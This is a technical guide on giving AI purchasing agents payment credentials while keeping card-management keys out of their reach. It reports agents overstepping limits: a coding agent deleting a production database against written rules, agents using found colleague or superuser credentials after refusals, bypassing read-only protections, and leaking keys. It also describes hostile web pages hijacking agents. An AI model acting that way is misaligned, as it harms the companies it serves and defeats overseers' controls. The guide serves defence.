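The following design is for the purchasing agent in the worked example, with one Stripe card limited to $200 a month and a cardholder limit of $3,000. It has four operations:

| Operation | The agent sends | The broker checks | The issuer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| `card_status` | Nothing | Which agent is asking | A request to read that agent's card |
| `freeze_card` | Nothing | Which agent is asking, and that its card is active | A change of status to `inactive` |
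| `lower_limit` | An amount | That the amount is above zero and below the current limit | A new amount, with all other settings unchanged |
| `request_increase` | An amount and a reason | The length of the reason and the number of requests that day | Nothing; the request goes to a person |

The agent logs in to the broker with its own password or token, and the broker looks up which card belongs to it. The agent never specifies a card, because an attacker who controlled the agent could then try the identifiers of other cards. The reply to `card_status` should contain only the card's status, limit and remaining allowance, because the issuer's full response may include details that the agent doesn't need.

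`freeze_card` needs few checks because misuse wastes time but doesn't lose the company money. A malicious web page might trick the agent into freezing its own card, and a person would then have to reactivate it. The broker should alert someone whenever the agent freezes its card.

Lowering a limit needs the most care. Checking that the new amount is smaller isn't enough, since $100 a day allows more spending than $200 a month. The broker therefore accepts an amount and nothing else, and follows these steps:

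1. Block other changes to the card until this one has finished.
2. Read the card's current settings from the issuer.
3. Stop unless the card has exactly one spending limit, which is monthly and covers all merchant categories.
4. Stop unless the new amount is at least $1 and lower than the current limit.
5. Send the new amount, with the monthly period filled in by the broker.
6. Read the card again. If anything else has changed, freeze it and alert a person.

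Without the first step, two simultaneous requests could raise the limit. Suppose the agent asks for limits of $50 and $150 at once. Both requests read the current limit of $200 and pass the check. If the broker sends the $50 request first, the $150 request then raises the limit from $50 to $150. The same thing could happen if a person lowers the limit in Stripe's dashboard between steps 2 and 5, and the broker can't prevent it. Someone who urgently needs to stop the agent's spending should freeze the card instead.

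The $1 minimum matters at issuers such as Lithic, where a card limit of zero means no limit. Step 3 rejects changes to unusual settings, which is easier to get right than working out whether a complicated change would let the agent spend more.

The broker must refuse everything outside these four operations. It shouldn't offer a general function that adds the key to the agent's API requests and forwards them, because that would give the agent all the key's powers without showing it the key. If a request contains an unexpected field, such as a period or a list of categories, the broker should reject the whole request so that a later code change can't accidentally let the field through.

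It also has to refuse requests to unfreeze a card, create a cardholder, top up or transfer funds, change webhooks, or edit a card's metadata. In the example in Stripe's guide, the metadata includes an allowed merchant, which the company's server can check before approving a purchase. An agent that could edit that field could choose its own merchant.

Some agents need a new card for each purchase. For them, the company can add a fifth operation, `open_card`, which takes only an amount. The broker first adds the new card's limit to the limits of all cards it has opened that month, and refuses the request if the total exceeds the budget. Otherwise, it creates a single-use card for a fixed cardholder and returns the card's details. With a budget of $200, an agent that has opened three cards for $60 each can't open a fourth for $30, even if it has spent only $100 so far. The broker can return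 unspent money to the budget once a card has closed and its purchases have settled. If the agent also keeps its original card, that card's limit has to count towards the same budget.

The broker needs its own management key, which at Stripe should be a restricted key whose only write permission is `issuing_card_write`. This key can still open cards and raise their limits, which makes the broker a target. An attacker who takes over the broker can raise spending on the agent's cards to the cardholder limit of $3,000, but not to the full $5,000 balance. The broker must also run somewhere the agent can't read its files or memory, or the agent could take the key.

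At Privacy.com, a broker can offer the same operations, but its key always gives access to the whole account, so a takeover of the broker would do more damage.

### The case for letting an agent manage its cards

Issuers promote agent-managed cards mainly for convenience. Hill, writing for Stripe, describes developers who automate their own business spending and marketplaces that issue cards to sellers, whose agents pay suppliers. A company that places hundreds of small orders a day doesn't want a person to create each card, and an agent that has to wait for a bigger budget may miss a purchase.

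There is also a security argument for letting an agent open its own cards. Privacy.com's guide recommends a single-use card for each one-off purchase, with a limit close to the expected price. If a merchant leaks that card's number, a thief can't use it. An agent that opens its own cards can follow this advice for every order, while a company that creates cards by hand will probably give the agent one card with a generous limit and leave it open for months.

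Speed matters most when freezing a card. An agent that watches transactions can freeze the card within seconds of a suspicious purchase, at any hour, and prevent further purchases.

A broker preserves most of these benefits. Single-use cards protect against merchants that leak card numbers, whether the agent or another program opens the cards. The agent can open a card with `open_card`, or freeze its card through the broker, as quickly as it could by calling the issuer directly. It can no longer raise its own budget, which is what the limit is meant to prevent.

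Letting the agent freeze its own card also works only while the agent is behaving properly. An agent controlled by hostile text has no reason to freeze the card it is misusing. A company that wants fast freezing should give the job to a separate monitoring program that reads transactions and can call `freeze_card` but never reads product pages or supplier emails.

The better objection to a broker is that someone has to write it, keep it running and update it when the issuer's API changes, and a bug in it could block legitimate purchases. For a small company, a broker may not be worth that work. If the agent's card has a limit of $200 a month and the Issuing balance is $300, with no automatic top-ups and no credit line, a key that can only write cards lets the agent exceed its limit by at most $100. With a $50,000 balance, the agent could use the same key to exceed its limit by $49,800.

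## Letting the agent pay without a management key

An agent needs a payment credential to buy something, but it doesn't need a management key. A separate program can fetch the credential for the agent, or the issuer can offer a card made for agents. A wallet can release a card after a person approves the purchase, and a program can issue a token that works for only one seller, up to a set amount. The methods differ in which key the agent still holds afterwards and what that key lets it change.

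### A separate program creates the card

In the simplest arrangement, a separate program, such as a broker with an `open_card` operation, holds the management key, creates the card and passes only the card details to the agent. A company with one agent may not need a program, because a person can create a card in the issuer's dashboard and copy its details into the agent's settings. Either way, the agent has no issuer key, so it can't change a limit, open a card or add money. It can spend only what remains on the cards it has received.

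A program that creates single-use cards should also set a spending limit on each card and activate it. Stripe's example request limits the card to one payment but does neither. Without its own spending limit, the card gets Stripe's default of $500 a day, so an agent meant to buy a $60 keyboard could buy a $480 monitor instead.

Many merchants test a card by sending a request for $1 or less that they never collect. Stripe allows one such request without using up a single-use card, but declines a second. A declined purchase doesn't use up the card either, so the agent can try again. Stripe cancels the card after the first approval above $1.

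Even then, a merchant can still collect money through a force post, a charge it never asked the issuer to approve. Network rules require Stripe to process these charges. In one of Stripe's examples, a single-use card is charged $15 and closed, then charged another $5, which the company may have to dispute.

The program also needs a safe way to hand over the card details. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* advises developers of hosted agents to write them to a file, because text that a command prints can remain in the model's transcripts and in logs. The file helps less if the model then reads it to fill in the checkout form. Having a small program fill in the form keeps the number away from the model. Anyone who finds a long-lived card's number in an old transcript can spend what remains of its limit, while a used single-use card's number no longer works.

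When the program claims a card number at Meow, it gets a reveal token, which it exchanges for the card details in another request. According to Meow's *Reveal Card PAN*, that request carries the reveal token where the API key would normally go. The program could therefore apparently give the agent the token and keep the key, although Meow also lists the `cards:write` scope as a requirement.

### Mercury's agent cards

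Mercury lets the agent hold an API token, because only people can create agent cards, change their limits or unfreeze them. An administrator or a colleague with permission to manage cards creates a virtual card in the app, ticks the "Agent" box and sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit. The agent can fetch the card details through the API or Mercury's command-line program, but not through Mercury's MCP server. The API request goes to a separate address that, according to Mercury's *Vault*, reveals details only for agent cards.

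Mercury's help page contradicts itself, saying that an agent can never create new cards but also that it can create non-agent cards through the API. Mason's *Vault API*, Mercury's announcement of the feature, specifies that the API refuses to create a card marked as an agent card.

The API places no such restrictions on ordinary virtual cards. Mercury's *Issue and manage cards via API* describes requests that create them, change their limits at any time and unfreeze them. A spending limit is optional. Mercury requires each cardholder to be an existing user on the account, but the agent could still open cards in a colleague's name.

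The agent would still need the card number to pay with one of these cards. It might get the number through a browser logged in to Mercury, or from an employee who pastes it into a chat.

A bigger risk comes from cards whose details the agent already has. Mercury's chief executive, Immad Akhund, told Fast Company that customers had been giving agents ordinary virtual cards by hand before the new product existed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*. If one of these customers now gives the same agent an API token that can update cards, the agent can raise the old card's limit from, say, $200 to $20,000 and spend the money using the number it already has. Before connecting an agent to the API, a company should cancel every ordinary card whose details the agent has seen.

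### What else a Mercury token can do

Mercury says its protections cap a customer's exposure at the limits on its agent cards. This is true of card purchases, but some tokens can also send money without a card. Mercury's *Getting Started* describes three types:

| Token | What it can do | Must the customer list permitted IP addresses? |
|---|---|---|
| Read Only | Fetch all available data on the account | No |
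| Read and Write | Send payments without an administrator's approval and manage recipients | Yes |
| Custom | Only what its chosen scopes allow | For some scopes |

With a Read and Write token, an agent whose card has a $200 limit could add a recipient and send $50,000 from the company's checking account. Mercury's index of API requests includes a note that a payment "may require approval", but a company shouldn't rely on that, because Mercury also describes the token as able to pay without approval. The list of IP addresses stops a thief who copies the token to another computer, but not the agent, because the agent's own server has to be on the list.

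A Read Only token may be enough to fetch the card details, since that request only reads data. Mercury doesn't say which permission the request needs, so a company has to test this. If the token works, the agent can pay without being able to change anything in the account. But then any Read Only token the company has given its bookkeeping software might also reveal agent card numbers, and these tokens work from any IP address.

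A Read Only token would also let the agent see the account's balances and transactions, although according to Mercury's help page it would not expose the rest of the account's data. A Custom token could be narrower, if Mercury offers a suitable scope. For an agent that also pays suppliers, the `RequestSendMoney` scope lets it propose payments that an administrator must approve.

Mercury says an agent can read only the cards the customer assigns to it, but the setup instructions include no step that ties a card to a particular token. If a company gives three agents a $200 card each, it should assume that any one of them could spend the full $600 until a test shows otherwise.

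According to Mercury's *API Token Security Policies*, Mercury removes permissions that a token hasn't used within 45 days and deletes tokens that go unused for that long. An agent's token therefore keeps an unused permission to send payments for the first 45 days. An agent that uses its token only for a quarterly purchase will lose the token between purchases.

Mercury holds the customer responsible for an agent's purchases, as it would for an employee's. Its fraud process covers card details stolen by an outsider, "not your own agent". If a hostile web page tricks the agent into buying something, the customer may well bear the loss, so the card's limit should be an amount the customer can afford to lose.

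### A person approves each purchase in Link

Link's wallet for agents releases a one-time card or a token for each purchase that the wallet's owner approves. The owner first grants the agent access through OAuth, with the scope `payment_methods.agentic`. For each purchase, the agent submits a spend request with the amount and a description of at least 100 characters. If the agent needs a card, the request must also include the seller's name and web address. The owner has 30 minutes to approve the request on Link's website or in its app.

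The agent keeps its OAuth connection and can submit any number of requests, but it can't spend anything without the owner's approval. If the price goes up, the agent can update an approved request, and the owner has to approve the higher amount. The same update can change the seller's web address. Stripe doesn't say whether that change alone needs a new approval, so a developer should test it. The agent also writes the description that the owner reads, so the owner's approval is a weaker check if a hostile page has misled the agent.

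This method is slow. A purchase at 3 a.m. fails unless the owner is awake, and the command-line program stops waiting after 10 minutes by default, well before the owner's time to respond runs out. The wallet is available only to customers in the US and Canada, though they can buy from sellers elsewhere.

Hill writes that Stripe plans to let people set spending limits in Link and choose when an agent can buy without further approval. This would remove most of the delay. But the limit would then control spending in place of the approval, so a company would again have to check which logins and connections can change the limit.

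### Tokens for one seller and one amount

A Shared Payment Token (SPT) lets a particular seller charge a payment method saved in someone else's Stripe account, without seeing the card number. Stripe built SPTs in late 2025, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). According to Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken*, the request must include a payment method, seller details, a currency and a maximum amount. An expiry time is optional. The account that issued a token can revoke it at any time.

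Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes the agent as creating the token. Doing this from a program requires an API key with the `shared_payment_token_write` permission, according to Stripe's permissions reference. A key with only this permission can't open a card or raise a card's limit, so it isn't a management key. Leaving it with the agent is still dangerous, because whoever creates a token chooses the seller and the maximum amount. The token's limits restrict the seller and anyone who steals the token, but an agent with the key could issue a $5,000 token to an attacker's shop.

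The payment method behind the token then has to stop the charge. If it is a Stripe card with a $200 limit, a $5,000 charge should fail because the card's issuer still has to approve it. If the account also contains the company's main credit card, the agent could use that instead. Digital Commerce 360 reports that the lenders Affirm and Klarna also use SPTs, so some tokens may not involve a company card. It is therefore safer to have a separate program create the tokens and give the agent only the token it needs.

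Visa and Mastercard have their own systems for agent tokens, called Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Stripe says either network can create a token from a Stripe card, but its guide doesn't specify the permission required.

Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, bases its agent cards on Visa's system. A customer sets up a fund, which is a budget with spending rules, and the agent requests a credential to spend from it. According to Ramp's *Agent Cards*, the agent receives a card number and security code that work at one merchant, up to the requested amount. They expire after the first authorization or after 12 hours, whichever comes first.

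With Ramp, the agent creates the credential itself. Its connection has the permissions of the Ramp user who set it up, and creating a credential requires a scope called `spend_limits:write`. Judging by its name, the scope may also allow changes to spending limits, which would let an agent raise the limit on the fund it spends from. Ramp doesn't clarify this in its guide. Until a company has tested it, an employee who can spend from only one small fund, rather than a finance administrator, should connect the agent.

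Ramp and Mercury disagree about how much an agent should be able to do through an API. Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents* argues that a platform isn't built for agents if someone has to log in to adjust a policy, whereas Mercury deliberately requires a login to change an agent card's limit. Ramp gives the agent a new credential for every purchase, so a merchant that leaks an old one does no harm. But Mercury's approach is easier to check, because the API rejects any request to raise an agent card's limit, whatever permissions the token has.

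Ramp also claims that a thief who intercepts one of its tokens can't use it. This is true once the agent has paid, but before then a thief could presumably use the token at the same merchant, up to the same amount.

Companies that use network tokens should also find out what happens when a card doesn't support them. In that case, Crossmint, which provides payment tools for agents, supplies the user's saved card, encrypted so that only the holder of a private key can read it. If the agent has that key, it gets card details that it can presumably reuse elsewhere.

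### One purchase with a card and with a token

Suppose the agent is buying a keyboard for $60, including delivery and tax. It has a budget of $200 a month, and a separate program holds the Stripe key.

With a single-use card, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent asks the program for $60.
2. The program checks that $60 remains in the budget. It then creates an active virtual card with a limit of $60 per purchase and a payment count of one.
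3. The program retrieves the card's details and passes them to the agent.
4. The agent enters them at the checkout. The shop tests the card with a $1 request and then asks for $60. Stripe approves the purchase and cancels the card.

An SPT replaces the card details with a token. In this version, the agent already has a Stripe card with a $200 monthly limit, which the program has saved as a payment method:

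1. The agent sends the program the amount and the shop's identifier.
2. The program checks the budget and looks up the shop in a list of approved sellers.
3. The program creates a token for that shop, with a maximum of $60 and an expiry time one hour away.
4. The agent sends the token to the shop with its order, and the shop uses it to charge $60 through Stripe. The card's own limit still applies.

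The program needs the list of approved sellers because the agent supplies the seller's identifier. Without the list, a hostile product page could give the agent an attacker's identifier, and the program would create a valid token for the attacker.

If a hostile page takes control of the agent just before it pays, the company should lose no more than about $60, whether the agent uses the card or the token. The card isn't restricted to the keyboard shop, so the agent could spend the money at any shop that accepts it, but only the keyboard shop can collect with the token.

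The difference is larger if the agent holds the program's key. If that key has `issuing_card_write`, the agent could raise its spending to the $3,000 cardholder limit in the earlier example. An agent whose key has only `shared_payment_token_write`, in an account with no other payment method, could pay any seller that accepts SPTs, but only up to its card's $200 limit.

### Choosing by task

The choice depends mainly on how often the seller will charge and whether it accepts tokens. For a one-off purchase, a company can work through these steps:

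1. If a person should see the purchase first and the order can wait half an hour, use Link or another approval step.
2. If the seller accepts SPTs, have a separate program create one for the exact total.
3. Otherwise, have the program create a single-use card.

A subscription needs a card that the merchant can charge repeatedly, so single-use cards won't work. Ramp's agent cards won't work either, because they don't yet support payments that the merchant starts. The company should open a separate card for each subscription and set the monthly limit slightly above the price, so that a large price increase or an unrelated purchase is declined. The card can be a Mercury agent card or a virtual card that a person or program creates elsewhere. If a person enters the card details when signing up, the agent never needs to see them.

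Companies that buy goods for resale, or to fulfil customers' orders, can't do this on Stripe's standard programme, because Stripe lets them create only single-use cards there.

An agent that makes many small payments can quickly run out of single-use cards. Under Stripe's standard limit of 25 new cards a week, ten purchases a day would use them up on the third day. A card with a low daily or monthly spending limit works better if the payments go to many sellers. If they all go to one seller, such as a data service that charges a few cents per request, a reusable SPT may be safer because no other seller could use it. Orb, a billing company, says a recurring SPT can cover several charges within its maximum, so a $20 token could pay for hundreds of requests.

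Each method also costs some speed or fails at some sellers:

| Method | Speed | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use card from a separate program | A few API requests per purchase | Subscriptions, or orders that the shop charges in parts |
| Mercury agent card | No delay, unless a person has to raise the limit | Sellers that don't take Mastercard online |
| Link | Up to 30 minutes per approval | Customers outside the US and Canada; subscriptions, with a one-time card |
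| SPT from a separate program | One or two API requests per purchase | Sellers that don't accept SPTs |
| Ramp agent card | A request per purchase | Subscriptions, some bill-payment services and sellers that require 3D Secure |

3D Secure is an extra identity check for online card payments. According to Ramp, lack of support for it affects purchases in the UK, the European Economic Area, India, Japan, Australia and a few other places. In Link, the agent can send the owner to a page to complete the check and then continue with the same request.

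SPTs are accepted by the fewest sellers, because each seller has to support them. Even a seller that already uses Stripe may have to change its billing software. For example, sellers that use Lago, another billing company, have to ask it to turn the feature on.

An exact limit can also block a legitimate purchase. Stripe notes that some checkouts don't show delivery charges or tax until the buyer has entered card details. If the keyboard costs $60 before delivery, a card with a $60 limit will fail. The program can allow a small margin, such as $10, which raises the possible loss by the same amount. With an SPT, the agent should get the final total from the seller before it asks for the token.

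## Where to keep the management key, and what agents have done with keys they found

Leaving the management key out of the agent's instructions isn't enough to stop the agent from finding it, because the company still has to store the key somewhere.

### A token in an unrelated file

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. Crane, the company's founder, gives his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

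The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It looked for the API token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then deleted the live database and the backups in the same volume with a single request.

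Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that his company had no idea it could also delete volumes. He says every Railway token has full powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's version, which is that customers could already create tokens for a single workspace or project, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, since the narrower options on Abdelwahab's list, apart from OAuth, restrict which projects a token can reach but not what it can do there.

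Crane and Railway both say the data has been recovered (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway has also changed its API so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours, as they already did in the dashboard. Approved card purchases can't be undone in these ways.

Written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands, and when Crane asked, it listed the ones it had broken. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence of what caused them, but the rules clearly didn't prevent the deletion.

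### Other keys that agents have exposed or used

Anyone who can talk to an agent may be able to get a key that the agent can read. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lost an API key this way in March 2026 (METR, 2026). One of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server, with a web dashboard that should have required a Google login. A bug silently disabled the login, leaving the dashboard open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the dashboard and got the key by asking an agent for it.

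The attacker used the key to run AI models for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits, which METR had received for free. METR's own research uses so much computing that a flood of error messages looked normal, and at the time METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key. The agent handed over the key, and a person then misused it.

AI developers have seen their own models misuse credentials too. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes a case in which a model uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a computing cluster. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, reports that earlier versions of the model reached credentials the company had withheld. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, during an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, had used publicly exposed credentials for four accounts on other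 services.

### How often agents use credentials they find

Incidents show that agents do this, but not how often. Two experiments from November 2026 give rates.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 recorded sessions in which people worked with a coding agent, cut each one off partway through, and had three newer models continue from there. A fourth model played the user and simulated the output of the agent's commands. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to upload its code and open a request to merge it. The server rejects the agent's own credential, and a nearby file contains a valid one belonging to a named colleague.

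The models used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to do so. In one run, it reasoned that "switching accounts might be risky" but switched anyway. When the user objected, it used the colleague's account again to close the request. The rate among agents that see such a credential is probably higher, because in some sessions the agent never ran a command that would have revealed it.

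In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open models a range of database tasks under accounts with limited permissions. One table in the database held the name and password of a superuser, an account with full control. The agents saw the password in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24 of those, or nearly one in four.

All but one of those uses came after the database had refused something the agent tried. In 18 of the 24, the user had asked for a table change that the agent's account wasn't allowed to make, so the agent made it as the superuser. Two of the 24 ended in permanent data loss. Qwen3.5-9B used the password in 20 of the 70 trials where it saw the password, and Gemma-4-12B did so in 4 of 34.

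These figures come from a count that Kaya and colleagues made after the experiment. They learned little from the task they had designed to measure this, because no agent found the password in 288 trials. But in 127 of those trials, the agent guessed administrator names and tried to log in with them. The database rejected every attempt, but a broker or vault that still had its default password might have let the agent in.

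Across all 4,032 trials, the agents used the password 0.6% of the time. At that rate, an agent doing 50 such tasks a day would use it about twice a week. This estimate is rough because most of the uses came from one kind of task and the models were far weaker than the best available. But better models aren't necessarily more restrained. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks.

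Two larger benchmarks count all unauthorised actions on harmless tasks, not just the use of credentials. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers about 7,500 runs of 500 scenarios and reports rates from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the agent product and the model. The product mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 27.7% in Claude Code. *SNARE* (2026) reports a rate of 19.5% over 10,000 runs, and includes an example in which an agent copies production credentials into other files, which shows that a key can spread beyond the place where someone left it.

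Agents also give credentials away. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested seven models and found that they disclosed credentials to phishing sites and other illegitimate destinations. This happened even when the agent was only monitoring an inbox and nobody had asked it to log in anywhere.

None of these experiments used a card-issuing key, so the rate of misuse by purchasing agents is unknown. Models may be more careful with payment keys than with database passwords. But refusals led to most of the misuse in Kaya and colleagues' trials, and a purchasing agent regularly encounters refusals when its purchases are declined.

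A written rule helps, but it doesn't stop every model. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent had to edit a file marked read-only, and the models got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. After Lim and Neo added a project rule against this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it, while Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions. A company should tell its agent to use only the credentials it was given, but store the management key as if the agent will ignore that rule.

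### Listing what the agent can read

The first step is to list every place where the agent could find a key, or something that leads to one:

| Place | What may be there |
|---|---|
| Environment variables | Keys that a hosting platform or start-up script passes to every program |
| Configuration files | Keys in `.env` files, and in old copies of them |
| Repository history | Keys that a developer deleted but that remain in earlier versions |
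| Logs | Keys that a program printed while someone was debugging it |
| Tool settings | Keys for MCP servers and command-line programs |
| Databases | Keys in an application's settings table |
| Browser sessions | An administrator's login to the issuer's dashboard |
| Email and text messages | Login codes and links for resetting passwords |
| Cloud metadata service | Temporary credentials for the company's cloud account |

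Chen, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, found that debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities that leaked credentials in skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent a task. When an agent runs a program, the output goes into the model's context instead of just appearing on a person's screen, so the model can use or repeat any key in it.

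Tool settings are another common source of keys. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, 2,117 of which still worked. Private configuration files are presumably far more numerous, and an agent can often read its own.

For a Stripe account, a text search covers much of the list because live keys have recognisable prefixes: `rk_live_` for restricted keys, `sk_live_` for secret keys and `sk_org_` for keys that cover a whole organisation. The search won't find logins, or keys that are encrypted or encoded.

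The company also has to keep the key away from its other agents. At PocketOS, a coding agent found the token, which was on a user's own machine, according to Abdelwahab. An engineer who keeps a live Stripe key on a laptop exposes it to any coding agent that runs there, even if the purchasing agent runs on a well-protected server. Engineers can usually work with sandbox keys instead, which can't affect live cards.

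### Why an environment variable doesn't hide the key

Stripe recommends keeping keys in a secrets vault, a service that encrypts keys and releases them only to approved programs and people. For customers who can't use a vault, it suggests environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Storing the key in one keeps it out of the source code, so a developer can't accidentally publish it with the code.

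Storing the key in an environment variable doesn't protect it from an agent. A program normally passes its environment variables to any program it starts, so an agent that can run commands can list them and see the key. Removing the variable from the agent's environment usually isn't enough if the broker runs under the same user account, because operating systems mainly separate users from one another, not programs run by the same user. The agent can usually still read the broker's files, including the file the broker loads its variables from, and often the variables themselves.

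File permissions have the same weakness. An agent that runs as the file's owner can read a file restricted to that owner, and in the read-only experiment, agents readily changed permissions that got in their way. Encrypting the file doesn't help much either, because the broker has to keep the decryption password somewhere too.

*Agent Authenticator* describes how hostile text that takes control of an agent can also get around safeguards that run inside the agent's own process. A filter that removes keys from what the model sees is therefore useful against accidents, but it shouldn't be the only thing between the agent and the key.

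### A separate process, machine and cloud identity

The company needs to run the program that holds the key as a separate process, on a separate machine and under a separate cloud identity. A cloud identity is the account under which a program runs at a provider such as Amazon Web Services, and it determines which of the company's secrets the program can read. Each of these separations covers a gap in the others:

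| Where the broker runs | Can an agent that runs commands get the key? |
|---|---|
| Same user account as the agent | Yes |
| Another user account on the same machine | Yes, if the agent has or gains administrator rights |
| Another machine with the same cloud identity | Probably, by asking the vault for it |
| Another machine with its own cloud identity | Only through a flaw in the broker or another credential |

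Companies often miss the third case. Programs in the cloud usually get their credentials from the metadata service, an internal address that any program on the machine can contact. If the agent's machine has the same identity as the broker's, the vault can't distinguish the agent's requests from the broker's.

For the company with the $200 card, the move looks like this:

1. Set up the broker on its own machine with its own cloud identity.
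2. Create a new restricted key for it. The old key was in a settings file the agent could read, so copies may exist elsewhere.
3. Save the new key directly in the vault, and let only the broker's identity read it.
4. Allow the agent's machine to connect to the broker's four operations, but not to log in to the broker's machine.
5. Expire the old key.

Whoever creates the key should use a computer with no agent on it, because Stripe displays the key on screen for the person to copy. Step 5 also saves the company from having to find every copy of the old key in its logs and repository history, because no copy works once the key has expired.

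Some evidence suggests that this kind of separation works. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested an agent platform that keeps credentials outside the agent's environment and adds them to the agent's requests. The platform sent no credential to three outside services that repeat back whatever they receive. While it was connected to GitHub, a request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of a key, so the platform hadn't sent the GitHub credential there. The agent's environment also couldn't reach the Google or Amazon metadata services during the test.

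The paper also scores each threat by likelihood and impact, before and after the separation. The risk that an agent discovers a credential falls from 20 to 4, but the risk from a connection with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements rather than measurements, but the smaller drop in the second risk supports limiting the broker to a few fixed operations as well as putting it on its own machine.

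A company that manages its one card by hand in the dashboard doesn't need to store a management key, and can expire any key that can create or change cards. If its website takes payments through the same Stripe account, the website still needs a key, but that key doesn't need permissions for cards.

### Limiting where a key works

Stripe customers can attach an access policy to a key that limits where the key works. The simpler kind lists permitted IP addresses. Stripe blocks requests from any other address and notifies the customer. Like Mercury's IP list, this stops a thief who copies the key to another computer, but not an agent that shares a server with the broker, because both send requests from the same address.

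Moving the broker to another machine may not fix this by itself. Servers on a private network often reach the internet through a shared gateway, so their requests all reach Stripe from the same address. The broker therefore needs its own outgoing address, and the policy should list only that one. Then, if the agent obtains the key, it won't work from the agent's machine.

Stripe's other, looser kind of policy can permit whole networks and countries, which suits companies whose servers often change address. In Stripe's example, a key works from any Amazon server in the United States. That blocks most of the internet but allows requests from every other Amazon customer's servers there, and from the company's own agent if it runs on an Amazon server in the US.

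An access policy also can't stop someone who has taken over the permitted machine. The attacker at METR added their own login to the researcher's server, so they could have sent requests from that server even if the key had worked nowhere else.

A company can also block the issuer's API on the agent's machine, since only the broker has to call it. If the issuer is Stripe, a complete block could stop the agent from paying, because many shops' checkout pages send card details to Stripe from the buyer's browser. The block works better when the agent's browser and its commands run on separate machines.

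### Credentials that lead to the key

An agent without the management key can still get one if it has a credential that can retrieve the key, replace it or create a new one. To find these credentials, a company can list everything that gives access to the key, then everything that gives access to each item on the list, and stop when it reaches items that no agent can use.

**Dashboard logins** are the first thing for most companies to secure. To create a secret key in Stripe's dashboard, a person has to enter a code that Stripe sends by email or text message. This stops an agent that has only a signed-in browser, but many AI office assistants can also read the administrator's email, where they could find the code.

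Someone with access to the Stripe dashboard may not need to create a key, because the dashboard can reveal keys that Stripe generated, such as the account's default secret key. Live keys that the customer created can't be revealed again once saved. Stripe's instructions for revealing a key don't mention entering a code. A company that doesn't use its default key should expire it. It should also keep administrators' logins out of any browser that an agent controls, and send login codes to an inbox and phone that no agent can read.

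**Access to the vault** is as powerful as the key itself. An agent that manages the company's cloud servers may have permission to read every secret, or to change who can read them. The second permission is easier to overlook because an agent that has it may be unable to read the key until it gives itself access.

**Deployment rights over the broker** let an agent use the key without seeing it. If a coding agent can change the company's software and a build system publishes each change automatically, the agent could add an operation to the broker that raises limits, or remove the check in `lower_limit`. It might do this with no bad intent, perhaps because someone reported that the broker keeps refusing requests. The broker's code and the build system's settings should be in repositories that agents can't publish from.

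**Permission to create keys** is rarer. According to Stripe's *Managed API keys*, an approved app with the `api_key_write` permission can create keys in its users' accounts. In the current preview, the app can create only unrestricted secret keys, so a restricted key with only this permission can lead to full control of every account that uses the app. Stripe says the general release will drop unrestricted keys and a future version will let apps create restricted ones.

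The email account that receives password resets also belongs on the list. If an agent handles supplier invoices in the same mailbox that an administrator uses for Stripe or the cloud provider, it may be able to reset the administrator's password and read the emailed code. Giving the agent a separate mailbox is one of the cheapest fixes.

### Replacing the key

Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one and shutting off the old one. When customers rotate a key in Stripe's dashboard, they can have the old key stop working immediately or keep working alongside the new one for up to seven days. The grace period is for planned changes. It lets customers update their programs one at a time and check the request log to make sure nothing still uses the old key.

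After a leak, the company should choose "Now" rather than the seven-day grace period, during which the old key still works. In the worked example with a $5,000 balance, an agent with the old key could use it to raise its spending to the $3,000 cardholder limit. If the seven days include the end of a month, the limit resets and the agent could spend the whole $5,000. With "Now", the broker will stop working until it gets the new key, but the agent can still pay with its existing cards.

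The order of the remaining steps matters too:

1. Freeze the agent's cards if it may have used the key.
2. Expire the old key immediately.
3. Look through the old key's request log for new cards, higher limits and transfers, and reverse them where possible.
4. Work out how the agent reached the key, and close that route.
5. Create a new key and give it to the broker.

A company that skips the third step may keep losing money after the leak, because rotating the key stops further changes but doesn't cancel cards the agent has already opened or lower limits it has raised. Skipping the fourth step is just as bad, because an agent that found the old key in a file will find the new one there too.

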